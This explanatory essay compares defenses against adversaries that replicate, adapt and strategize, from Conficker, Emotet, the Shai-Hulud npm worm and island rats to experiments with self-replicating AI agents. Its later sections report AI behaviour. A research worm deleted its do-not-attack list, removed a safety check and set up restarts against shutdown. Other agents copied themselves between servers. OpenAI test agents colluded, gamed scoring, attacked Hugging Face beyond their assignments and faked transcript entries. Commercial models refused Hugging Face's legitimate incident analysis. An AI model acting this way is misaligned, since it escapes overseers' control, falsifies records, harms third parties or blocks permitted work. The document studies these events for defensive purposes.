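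Filters have the same problem. Suppose one attempt in 20 has a feature that every filter misses, and each filter independently misses about 5 percent of the rest, so that it lets through one in ten overall. Two such filters let through 5.3 percent of attempts, instead of the 1 percent we would expect if all their misses were independent, and ten filters still let through 5 percent. If an adversary discovers the feature and builds it into every copy, the ten filters will stop none of them.

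Defenders also can't easily rule out shared weaknesses by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare. If the probability of ten layers failing together were one in ten billion, it would take ten billion trials on average to see it happen once. Even then, defenders would learn little about how the layers would hold up against an adversary that chose its attempts to exploit a shared weakness.

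Dung and Mai instead used reasoning to look for shared weaknesses. They considered seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. In their judgment, six of the seven could fail if a system drew dangerous lessons from its training and behaved differently in new situations. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it does not estimate how likely these failures are.

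### When stacking defenses helps

The chance that an adversary beats a set of stacked defenses comes closest to the product of its chances against each one when the defenses act at the same time, give the adversary little feedback and fail for separate reasons. Three-drug treatment for HIV meets all three conditions well when the drugs are unrelated and patients take every dose.

Defenses that act simultaneously prevent an adversary from saving partial progress. Simon illustrated the value of partial progress with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If there is a one in 100 chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long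 as Hora to finish a watch.

Defenders would like every adversary to have to start over after a setback, as Tempus did, but computer networks often let intruders keep their progress, as Hora did. An intruder who gets past the firewall may be able to stay on one machine for weeks while looking for a way through the next barrier. Reaching that barrier also confirms to the intruder that the method used on the first one worked.

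A defense can withhold feedback by delaying its effect, as the slow-acting poisons used against island rats do. Against copies that communicate, the delay would have to be long enough for most to take the bait before the first one affected could warn the rest.

Keeping the causes of failure separate takes deliberate work. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for faults that could affect all their backup systems at once and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. Defenses that use different technology can still share a weakness. If one administrator's password controls the firewall, the antivirus software and the backups, anyone who steals it can switch off all three. In the three-barrier example, a single method that worked on every barrier would reduce the average number of tries from 1,000 to ten, even if the adversary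 learned nothing from its failures.

The stack must also cover every route. If a second route has only one barrier, a strategic adversary that finds that route will get through after about ten tries, however well the three barriers on the first route work together.

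## What happened when one adversary had two of the properties?

Several past adversaries had two of the three properties, and they are the closest thing to a test of whether defenses against each property work when combined. In some cases, people supplied the second property. For example, a computer worm does not plan, but its author can watch what defenders do and release a new version. A worm and its author probably adapt more slowly than a combined system would, because the author has to write each new version. They are also easier to stop, since police can arrest the author.

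### Conficker

The Conficker worm copied itself between Windows computers and linked them into a botnet, a network of infected machines that one operator controls. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the contest between the worm's author and the people who tried to stop it.

Patching failed first, as it had against earlier worms. Microsoft released a patch on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January. At the end of December, the worm's author released a second version that also spread on USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept a computer safe.

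Defenders then tried to cut the author off from the infected machines. Every day, each copy of the worm calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried them in search of new instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses, whereas defenders had to block all 250 every day. The security company FireEye had recently tried the same thing against another botnet, Srizbi. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control after it ran short of money.

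This time the defenders had more help. Microsoft, academic researchers and the companies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the body that coordinates the address system, waived its registration fees. When the group announced itself on February 12, 2009, it had already secured every address on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

Four days later, a version appeared that could receive updates without using the addresses. By early March another version had appeared, which generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. Its copies could also pass updates directly to one another. The new lists would come into use on April 1. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 countries to cooperate, some of which said they needed a court order.

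The longer list made mistakes much more likely. If defenders overlooked one address in 100,000, they would miss one about every 400 days with 250 addresses a day, but every two days with 50,000. The group did miss two addresses in March, while the lists were still short, and the author used them to upgrade more machines. In all, nearly a million machines received the new version.

The longer list also had a drawback for the author, because each copy tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. An address that the defenders overlooked would reach about 1 percent of the machines in a day instead of all of them. Some members of the group suspected that the list was a decoy and that the direct exchange between copies was the real threat. In April, an update did spread through that exchange. It installed a program that sold fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought, according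 to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*.

Nearly all of the 15 people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Working Group had kept the author from controlling the botnet. But all 15 were members of the Working Group, and the April update shows that the author could still reach the upgraded machines. The Rendon Group also thought the author had not tried very hard, perhaps because of the publicity. The operators seem to have abandoned the worm later in 2009. Nearly three years after the outbreak, the Working Group was still giving internet providers lists of addresses to block, according to iTnews' *Killing Conficker, 1000 days on*.

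Removing the worm from infected machines went much worse. Asghari and colleagues measured the cleanup in 62 countries by counting machines still trying to reach addresses the defenders had taken over. In the median country, infections fell by 37 percent a year. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected, and at that rate the number would take about another 30 years to fall to one.

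Some countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centers to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. These countries did no better than the rest. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on. Providers may have ignored it because it no longer seemed dangerous, but the machines were still open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the internet addresses that showed signs of a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also showed signs of Conficker, though the overlap was only 6 percent when Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses day by day.

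### Emotet

Emotet, which appeared in 2014, spread by email. It stole messages from an infected computer and sent replies that seemed to continue real conversations, with a malicious document attached. The recipient had to open the document and agree to run the small program inside it, so Emotet relied on people to copy it. Its operators chose the lures, wrote new versions and rented other criminals access to infected computers.

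Antivirus software had trouble with Emotet because its code kept changing. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries attacked its network instead. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that they took over its servers and redirected the infected machines to servers of their own. They took about 700 control servers offline and found more than a million infected machines, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), the security company ESET's research blog. On April 25, the police used their control of the network to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

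This came close to eradication, but Emotet returned in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers they had already infected. The takedown met most of the conditions that make eradication work on islands, but it did not prevent new arrivals. Police removed the copies, but the operators, their code and their business partners remained.

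The operators also prepared for the next takedown. They changed the encryption and added components that collected details about each infected computer, partly to tell real victims from researchers studying the botnet.

Microsoft then did more to stop Emotet than the police had. Since July 2022, its Office programs have by default blocked macros in documents from the internet, and WeLiveSecurity (2023) found that infections fell sharply as a result. The operators had months of warning, because Microsoft announced the change early in 2022, introduced it in April and temporarily withdrew it after users complained. They still found no equally good replacement. They tried other kinds of file, ran three small campaigns in March 2023, and went quiet in April. WeLiveSecurity thinks they most likely stopped because they had no effective way to infect computers, but says they might also have been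 resting or have sold the botnet.

In June 2024, police were still looking for the person they believed was behind Emotet, The Hacker News reported. Blocking macros may have suppressed Emotet, but other criminals continued the trade in infected computers. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, describes high turnover among programs like Emotet after a large police operation in 2024, with new ones expanding as others disappeared.

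### Shai-Hulud

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of code that other people have published. The largest collection is npm, a registry owned by the software company GitHub. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through it. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to release infected versions of that developer's own packages, which other developers then installed.

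Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected npm packages on September 16. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the count above 500. The worm spread by itself, but people wrote it, started each outbreak and revised it between outbreaks.

The publishing key was the defense that failed. Npm treated anyone with a valid key as the package's owner, so it could not distinguish the worm from the developer. GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* then promised stricter authentication and wider use of "trusted publishing", which replaces long-lasting keys with credentials that expire within minutes. In December, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced plans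 for a review period in which the owner would have to approve a new version before anyone could install it.

The attackers adapted to these measures or got around them. New waves in November and December could destroy victims' data. In February 2026, a successor or imitation appeared in 19 packages, most posing as popular tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that on most machines it waited two to four days before starting its second stage, which makes it harder for victims to connect the damage to the package.

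According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the wave of Shai-Hulud that started on May 11, 2026 was the first that did not begin with a stolen credential. The attackers tampered with a software project's own release process, so npm issued them genuine short-lived credentials. GitHub's remedy did little to stop this because it protected against stolen keys, which the attackers no longer needed to get started. The worm also erased a victim's files if the victim responded in an obvious way, by canceling a stolen key.

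A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the May wave. On May 19, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026).

The worm's source code became public the day after the May wave began. GitHub soon took it down, but other people had probably already copied it, so arresting TeamPCP would no longer be enough to stop new versions. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again* reports that in August a variant called ChainDrop infected 444 packages with more than two billion combined monthly downloads. In September, after an absence of 111 days, an old version that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

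Detection has sometimes been very fast. On October 8, researchers spotted an infected package about 11 minutes after its release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in 11 minutes. With so few downloads before detection, the worm may well fail to reach another developer with publishing rights. But one case doesn't show that detection is usually this fast, and a package with 10 million downloads a week would have had about 11,000 in the same time.

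Faster blocking can also disrupt honest developers' releases. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, hundreds of them malicious, and that a person checks each detection before the company acts. If GitHub acted automatically and wrongly flagged 1 percent of packages, it would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

New defenses can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that an outsider could take over some packages by claiming a project name the owner had abandoned. GitHub announced a fix on October 2, and nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw. Bloom also estimates that AI coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them, which gives a worm of this kind more chances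 to spread.

Fourteen months after Shai-Hulud first appeared, defenders have ended individual outbreaks but have not stopped new ones from starting.

### Rats that learn

Rats reproduce and learn without a human strategist directing them. In November 2004, researchers in New Zealand put a radio collar on a male Norway rat and released him on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares (about 13 soccer fields) to find out how hard it would be to catch a rat that had just come ashore. *Intercepting the First Rat Ashore* (Russell, Towns and colleagues, 2005) describes the experiment.

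The standard methods failed, even though the researchers knew a rat was on the island and could at first track him by radio. He explored the whole island, avoided the traps, and then swam 400 meters across open water to another rat-free island. The researchers used DNA from his droppings to confirm that he was the same rat. They combined several methods of detecting and trapping him, and caught him with a trap baited with penguin meat 18 weeks after his release.

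A lone male could not have founded a population, but a pregnant female could have produced several litters in that time. It is less clear how much learning helped the rat evade capture. Norway rats are naturally wary of unfamiliar objects, and this one had plenty of food and no competitors, so he had little reason to risk a trap. Russell and colleagues concluded that methods that work on dense populations are unlikely to work on very small numbers of rats.

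Bait shyness, rats' refusal of a bait that has made them sick, is a clearer case of learning. It can develop even if the sickness begins hours after the meal. People who used fast-acting poisons learned to put out harmless bait for several days before adding the poison, so that rats would eat a full dose. Anticoagulants, which act more slowly, avoided bait shyness more reliably. After some rats became resistant to them, manufacturers brought out stronger ones in the 1970s.

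The stronger poisons work on islands, but they are more dangerous to other animals. In 2008, a team dropped one of them, brodifacoum, on Rat Island in Alaska. The rats disappeared, but workers also found more than 400 dead birds, including 46 bald eagles.

Rats learn what is good to eat by smelling the breath of other rats, but they do not seem to learn from a sick companion what is bad, which helps the people who poison them. In experiments that Bennett Galef and colleagues published in 1983, rats still came to prefer a food after meeting a companion that had eaten it and then become sick. Young rats can learn indirectly to avoid a food, by eating where wary adults eat. But a rat that survives poison cannot warn the rest of the colony, whereas a copy of a program could warn the other copies by sending a message.

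### Trucking firms that reopen

Some American trucking and bus companies reopen under a new name after being shut down. Regulators call them chameleon carriers. Like other firms, they plan around the rules, and they can also re-create themselves easily. One firm usually becomes one new firm rather than several, so this is not full replication and their number doesn't grow by itself. But reopening this way makes shutdown orders much less effective.

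A federal license to carry goods or passengers for hire costs $300. The owner of a closed firm can apply for a new license under a relative's name and keep the same trucks, drivers and customers, while the fines and safety record stay with the old company. An owner who expects to get away with this expects to lose no more than the cost of starting again. If that cost is $5,000, raising the fine from $20,000 to $2 million makes no difference to them.

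In August 2008, a bus crash near Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. Two months earlier, regulators had ordered the operator to stop running buses, but it had carried on under a new name. After the crash, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which licenses these companies, began comparing every application from a bus company or household mover with its records of firms in trouble.

That left out nearly all of the industry. Bus companies and household movers made up only about 2 percent of new applicants, according to *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO searched the records for applicants whose details matched those of an older firm with a reason to hide its past, and found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. About 18 percent of the matched applicants later had a crash that killed or injured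 someone, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. A match does not prove that a firm is a chameleon, but the difference in crash rates suggests that many of the matched firms were.

In 2012, Congress let the agency refuse or cancel a firm's license if the firm had hidden its connection to an earlier firm. In 2025, the agency began requiring new applicants to prove their identity with an official document and a face scan. This makes it harder to invent an owner, but a firm can still recruit a willing relative. After a truck crash in Indiana killed four people in February 2026, the Transportation Department took action against the carrier and other companies it believed were connected to the carrier. Regulators still close such firms one group at a time, often after someone has died.

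### A mixed record

| Case | Properties combined | Defense that failed | What defenders did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Replication, with a human strategist | Patching | Blocked the addresses it used for updates | Operators left; nearly a million machines still infected after six years |
| Emotet | Replication by email, with human strategists | Antivirus signatures, then the takedown | Blocked macros by default | Quiet since April 2023, as of that July; similar programs took its place |
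| Shai-Hulud | Replication, with human strategists | Publishing keys | Short-lived credentials, scanning and removal | Outbreaks end but new ones begin |
| Rats | Replication and learning | Standard traps and fast-acting poisons | Several methods at once; slow poisons | Often eradicated on islands, at some cost to other wildlife |
| Chameleon carriers | Strategy and cheap re-creation | Shutdown orders and fines | Vetting and identity checks | Continuing |

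The first defense against each adversary failed in at least some important instances, partly because the adversary had a second property. Patches could not stop a worm whose author had added other ways in, and fines could not deter a firm that could abandon its debts. But none of these adversaries grew without limit. Defenders usually found another measure that held their numbers down, though it took more work, needed more people to cooperate or did more harm to bystanders.

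The measures that worked best controlled something the adversary needed and could not easily replace. Emotet's operators could rebuild their servers but could not change the settings in Microsoft's software. Rats could avoid a trap, but few could leave an island. Trucking firms also need a license, and regulators control licenses completely, but this gives regulators much less power than it might because a new license is so cheap.

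Defenders also had time to find these measures because their opponents worked at human speed. Emotet took ten months to return. Conficker's author worked quickly but still left the Working Group nearly three weeks to prepare for the longer lists, and the group needed all of it. An adversary that could rewrite itself within hours would not have left the group enough time to telephone 100 countries.

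Well-known cases are a biased sample, though, because people write about the adversaries that were hard to stop. Suppose a defense stops 950 of 1,000 adversaries at the first attempt, and the other 50 make the news. Anyone who studied only those 50 would find that the defense failed every time.

The cases here show signs of this bias. At least three other malicious programs used the same Windows flaw as Conficker. One of them, Gimmiv, infected few computers, and hardly anyone remembers it. GitHub removes malicious packages every day that never make the news. In an earlier study, GAO found that 20 of about 220 bus companies that regulators had shut down in 2007 and 2008, or 9 percent, had probably reopened under another name. GAO warned that the true number was higher because it had counted only exact matches, but most of the companies may have stayed closed.

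The record also leaves out adversaries that hid too well to be noticed, which would make defenses look better than they are. Adversaries that defenders stopped easily are useful evidence about combinations only if they had two of the properties. Most malicious packages on npm steal data without copying themselves, so removing hundreds of them a day shows little about how often the same scanning would stop a worm directed by a strategist.

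## What have experiments with self-replicating AI agents shown?

Conficker's author had to write every new version of the worm, but researchers have since built worms that need no new code from their authors after launch, because an AI model works out how to attack each machine the worm reaches. Tests of these worms are the closest anyone has come to testing a combined system. They were run in laboratories with few or no defenses, so they are better evidence of what such a system can do than of what would stop it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company whose staff were defending it, but those agents did not copy themselves.

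### A worm that worked out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released a worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The network imitated a company's, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. The worm started on one compromised machine with no information about the others, and then ran without human help. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

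The worm used an open-weight AI model for its reasoning, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The model came out in 2025 and was small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers left the model unchanged but built software around it that recorded what the worm had tried, made it drop failed plans, and let its copies share passwords and divide up targets. They have withheld the code and the details someone would need to rebuild the worm.

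In an average run, the worm correctly identified the weakness in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven in two runs. The researchers confirmed these results by inspecting the machines directly, because the worm could edit its own logs.

Two of the published percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The researchers write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but they calculated that figure by dividing the average number of machines it took over (23.1) by the average number of weaknesses it identified (31.3). The worm took control of 70 percent of all 33 machines. (A setup mistake made one machine impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs, which lowered the average by at most two thirds of a machine.) The 61.8 percent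 they report for replication is a share of all 33 machines.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that 44 percent of individual attempts succeeded. This rate leaves out attempts in which the worm had misdiagnosed the weakness, as the paper's chart of every attempt across the 15 runs shows.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
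| Attacked a machine | 954 | | 100% |
| Identified its weakness correctly | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Took full control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Installed a working copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Nearly two thirds of attempts failed to take control, but the worm still took over most of the network because its copies kept trying. For example, they made about four attempts per run on one employee web portal. Only 4 of 64 attempts succeeded, so one attempt per run would have worked about once in 15 runs, whereas the worm got in four times. Some machines were much harder to take over than others. The worm took over three of them in every run and two of them only once. The researchers did not measure how much of the benefit of retrying came from learning rather than luck.

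When the worm identified a weakness but failed to exploit it, the cause was a mistake in its attack code about two thirds of the time. The researchers expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

### Why patching one flaw would not have stopped it

A single patch was enough to protect a machine from WannaCry. But in the Toronto network, only one of the 33 machines had the flaw that WannaCry used, so the same patch would have protected only that machine, which the worm took over in 8 of the 15 runs.

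Installing every available patch would have helped more, but it would not have been enough. According to the researchers' inventory, 15 machines had at least one catalogued software flaw of the kind a vendor can patch. The planted routes into the other 18 depended on problems such as weak passwords, careless settings and mistakes in the company's own programs. The University of Toronto points out that patches cannot fix weak passwords and careless settings.

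The researchers did not patch anything during the runs, so these conclusions come from their list of weaknesses rather than from a test. On five machines, the planted weakness was a password that the worm had to find elsewhere, so securing the machine where the password was stored could also have protected the machine it unlocked.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up descriptions of these flaws in a library of published security information. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines, or 61 percent, which is higher than its overall rate. The researchers only had to add documents to the library to enable the worm to exploit the new flaws.

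This test does not show how quickly a worm could start using a new flaw on its own. Because the worm had no internet access, the researchers supplied the documents, which included public instructions for exploiting two of the three flaws. But other attackers began exploiting one of the three within ten hours of its disclosure, far sooner than most organizations install a patch. The worm did not look for undiscovered flaws.

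### Defenses inside and outside its reach

The researchers gave the worm a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. Several times, it found the list and deleted the address of the machine it planned to attack next. Another safety check, meant to keep the worm from running outside the test network, malfunctioned on some machines and prevented new copies from starting. On several occasions, the copy that had launched them found the check, removed it and tried again. In two runs, the worm also arranged for copies to restart automatically if someone shut them down, though nobody had told it to do this or to tamper with the safeguards.

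The researchers relied on barriers in the software that ran the virtual machines, rather than on those checks, to contain the worm. Even a copy with full control of a virtual machine could not reach these barriers, which blocked nearly all outgoing traffic and let the worm download only files that the researchers had stored in advance. Nothing escaped, which is good evidence for placing controls beyond an adversary's reach, though the worm's task was to spread inside the network and it did not make a determined attempt to break out. Afterward, the researchers found a small gap in one of the rules, which they considered low risk.

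In one run, which the researchers left out of their averages, they accidentally packaged the test network's management passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The surviving rats on Henderson Island needed years to recover, but this copy could give each new copy everything it needed to get into the other machines.

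### What the test network lacked

The network was easy for the worm to spread through because every machine had a weakness, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, firewall or staff to respond. The results therefore show how well the worm exploited ordinary weaknesses, but not how well it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones or keep going while someone tried to remove it.

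In the main runs, every copy of the worm also relied on a model running on a shared bank of GPUs outside the simulated company. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers had given it administrator passwords for those machines, so it did not have to break in. No single run therefore showed the worm capturing machines and then relying entirely on them to run its model.

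The researchers also made the worm weaker than it might have been by leaving out features that would hide its activity, disguise its code or encrypt its messages. They left these out because they would have made the worm more useful to criminals without helping to answer the research question.

Security professionals disagree about how much the result matters outside the laboratory. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, argues that real networks are harder to spread through because they are inconsistent and contain old systems and security tools. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack, such as finding targets or writing deceptive emails, before they release a worm like this one. One expert quoted in Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, considers the worm a laboratory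 demonstration in a network full of easy targets.

But untidy networks can also help a worm. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that large companies tend to have trouble with the same weaknesses this worm exploited, including old systems and devices that nobody manages. He assumes that attackers are already working on something similar, though he sees no reason to panic. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), University of Toronto professor David Lie calls the work a "wake-up call" and adds that AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Lie gave the researchers feedback on their paper, so he is not fully independent.

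### Defenses that should still help

The Toronto researchers expect several familiar defenses to work against such a worm. One is segmentation, which divides a network so that each machine can reach only a few others. They also recommend checking every access request, even from inside the network, and removing software that a machine does not need. Defenders could use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems and to test patches faster. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, so defenders would have more time to respond than they had with Slammer.

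A rough calculation shows why it helps to combine segmentation with fixing weaknesses. Suppose each copy eventually spreads to 60 percent of the vulnerable machines it can reach, close to the share of the network the worm copied itself to.

| Machines a copy can reach | Share that are vulnerable | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | All | 19 |
| 32 | One in ten | 1.9 |
| 10 | All | 6 |
| 10 | One in ten | 0.6 |

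Neither measure brings the reproduction number below 1 on its own, but the two together do. This estimate may overstate the benefit of segmentation, because a worm that plans could look for the few machines that connect one segment to another. However, it also overstates how fast the worm spreads, because it leaves out competition between copies for the same targets and assumes that nobody removes any copies.

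Monitoring should help as well, at least at first. The worm left recognizable traces, such as using the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Wilkes suggests planting fake passwords that raise an alarm when used, and watching for unexplained GPU use. The Toronto researchers warn that a later worm could use the same reasoning to hide its traces, so these signs may not last.

AI companies' controls would do little to stop this worm. A company can close the account of someone who misuses a model on its servers, but the worm ran a model that its operators had downloaded. An attacker who controls the computer running a model can also get around the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

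### Copying the model as well

The copies in the Toronto worm's main runs depended on a model running elsewhere. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server and install everything it needed to run there, including the model's parameters. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy of the model answered requests.

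The best of four open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33 percent. Commercial models cannot access their own parameters to copy them, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 33 percent over a similar period. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

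These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. One larger open-weight model succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse (19 percent), but it refused in another 77. Counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. Refusals made a large difference here, though a determined attacker could get around many of them.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started an agent on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India, finding a different weakness each time. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention before the researchers ended it.

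If each step had a one-in-three chance of success and each copy had one attempt, a chain would complete all three steps about once in 27 tries. The experiment shows that such chains are possible, but they may not yet be reliable. However, a worm could try more than once. At the same success rate, its population would grow if each copy made more than three attempts on average before defenders removed it.

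The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no further defenses, and the researchers had given each machine the location of the next target.

In 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues tested only the copying step. Air and colleagues report that Pan's agent made a working copy in 70 percent of attempts with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, but that it had direct access to the target and did not need to break in. The lower rates for most models in the later study therefore don't show that AI became worse at copying itself.

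In the Toronto experiment and in Air and colleagues' work, people had told the agents to spread, so these experiments do not show whether an agent would spread without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to the system that managed its servers.

### Agents that organized themselves

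The Toronto researchers had programmed their worm's copies to cooperate. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began cooperating even though the company had intended to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. During the tests, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

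OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

Agents stuck on tasks that happened to be impossible looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they shared a system for downloading software with many other agents. On July 8, one of them started using that system as a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by July 13.

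The agents soon divided the work. One assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed signals for vetoing or halting one another's actions, though their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

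Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Others looked for agents near the end of their runs and pressed them to volunteer for such experiments. A group can run tests that a lone adversary would have good reason to avoid, because the remaining members can use the results even if the test disables the agent that ran it. Defenders therefore cannot assume that disabling an agent will keep the rest from learning about the defense.

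On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday, July 11, it discovered a weakness in how Hugging Face processed datasets. After another agent confirmed the weakness, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents already active on the board at that time, and more than 90 percent of them quickly took part. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignments, but they thought it would help their peers.

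Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, according to its technical timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the tests. Their explanation is better supported, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, whereas the METR investigators could also read the agents' reasoning.

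The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so instead of simply submitting them, they spent days trying to defeat that check. This behavior was strategic but mistaken, because OpenAI had not included the check.

The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent, contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this kind, but they could not rule out having missed larger deceptions. A defender who relies on an agent's own records would face the same problem, which is why the Toronto researchers inspected their machines directly.

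### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that looked for unusual activity flagged the intrusion. Staff removed the agents, closed the weakness in the dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had lost access by July 13. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that it had already done so.

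Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but the agents quickly tried something else each time. Failed actions give defenders more chances to notice an attack, but also more evidence to sort through. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the records with commercial AI models, which refused because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

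Hugging Face's response worked, but other factors also weakened the attack. Early on July 12, before the agents lost access, many of their runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why so many stopped at once. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because these runs ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them with the scoring.

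The agents could not replace those that stopped. Their numbers had grown only because OpenAI kept launching new batches, and there is no sign that any agent copied itself. A self-replicating group could have started new coordinators on the machines it had captured. Even without replication, what agents learned remained available after they stopped, because new agents could read the message board and join projects already under way.

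Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events only through July 13, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

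### Which properties each case tested

| Case | Self-replication | Adaptation | Strategy | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* | Yes, for up to seven generations | Yes, changed its approach after failures | Planned its attacks, but had no opponent to anticipate | No |
| Air and colleagues | Yes, in a chain of three copies | Yes, found a different weakness on each server | Planned its attacks, but had no opponent to anticipate | No |
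| Pan and colleagues | Yes, with direct access to the target | Did not need to adapt to a defense | No opponent to anticipate | No |
| OpenAI's agents | No | Yes, and shared what they learned | Yes, though partly against a check that did not exist | Yes, at Hugging Face |

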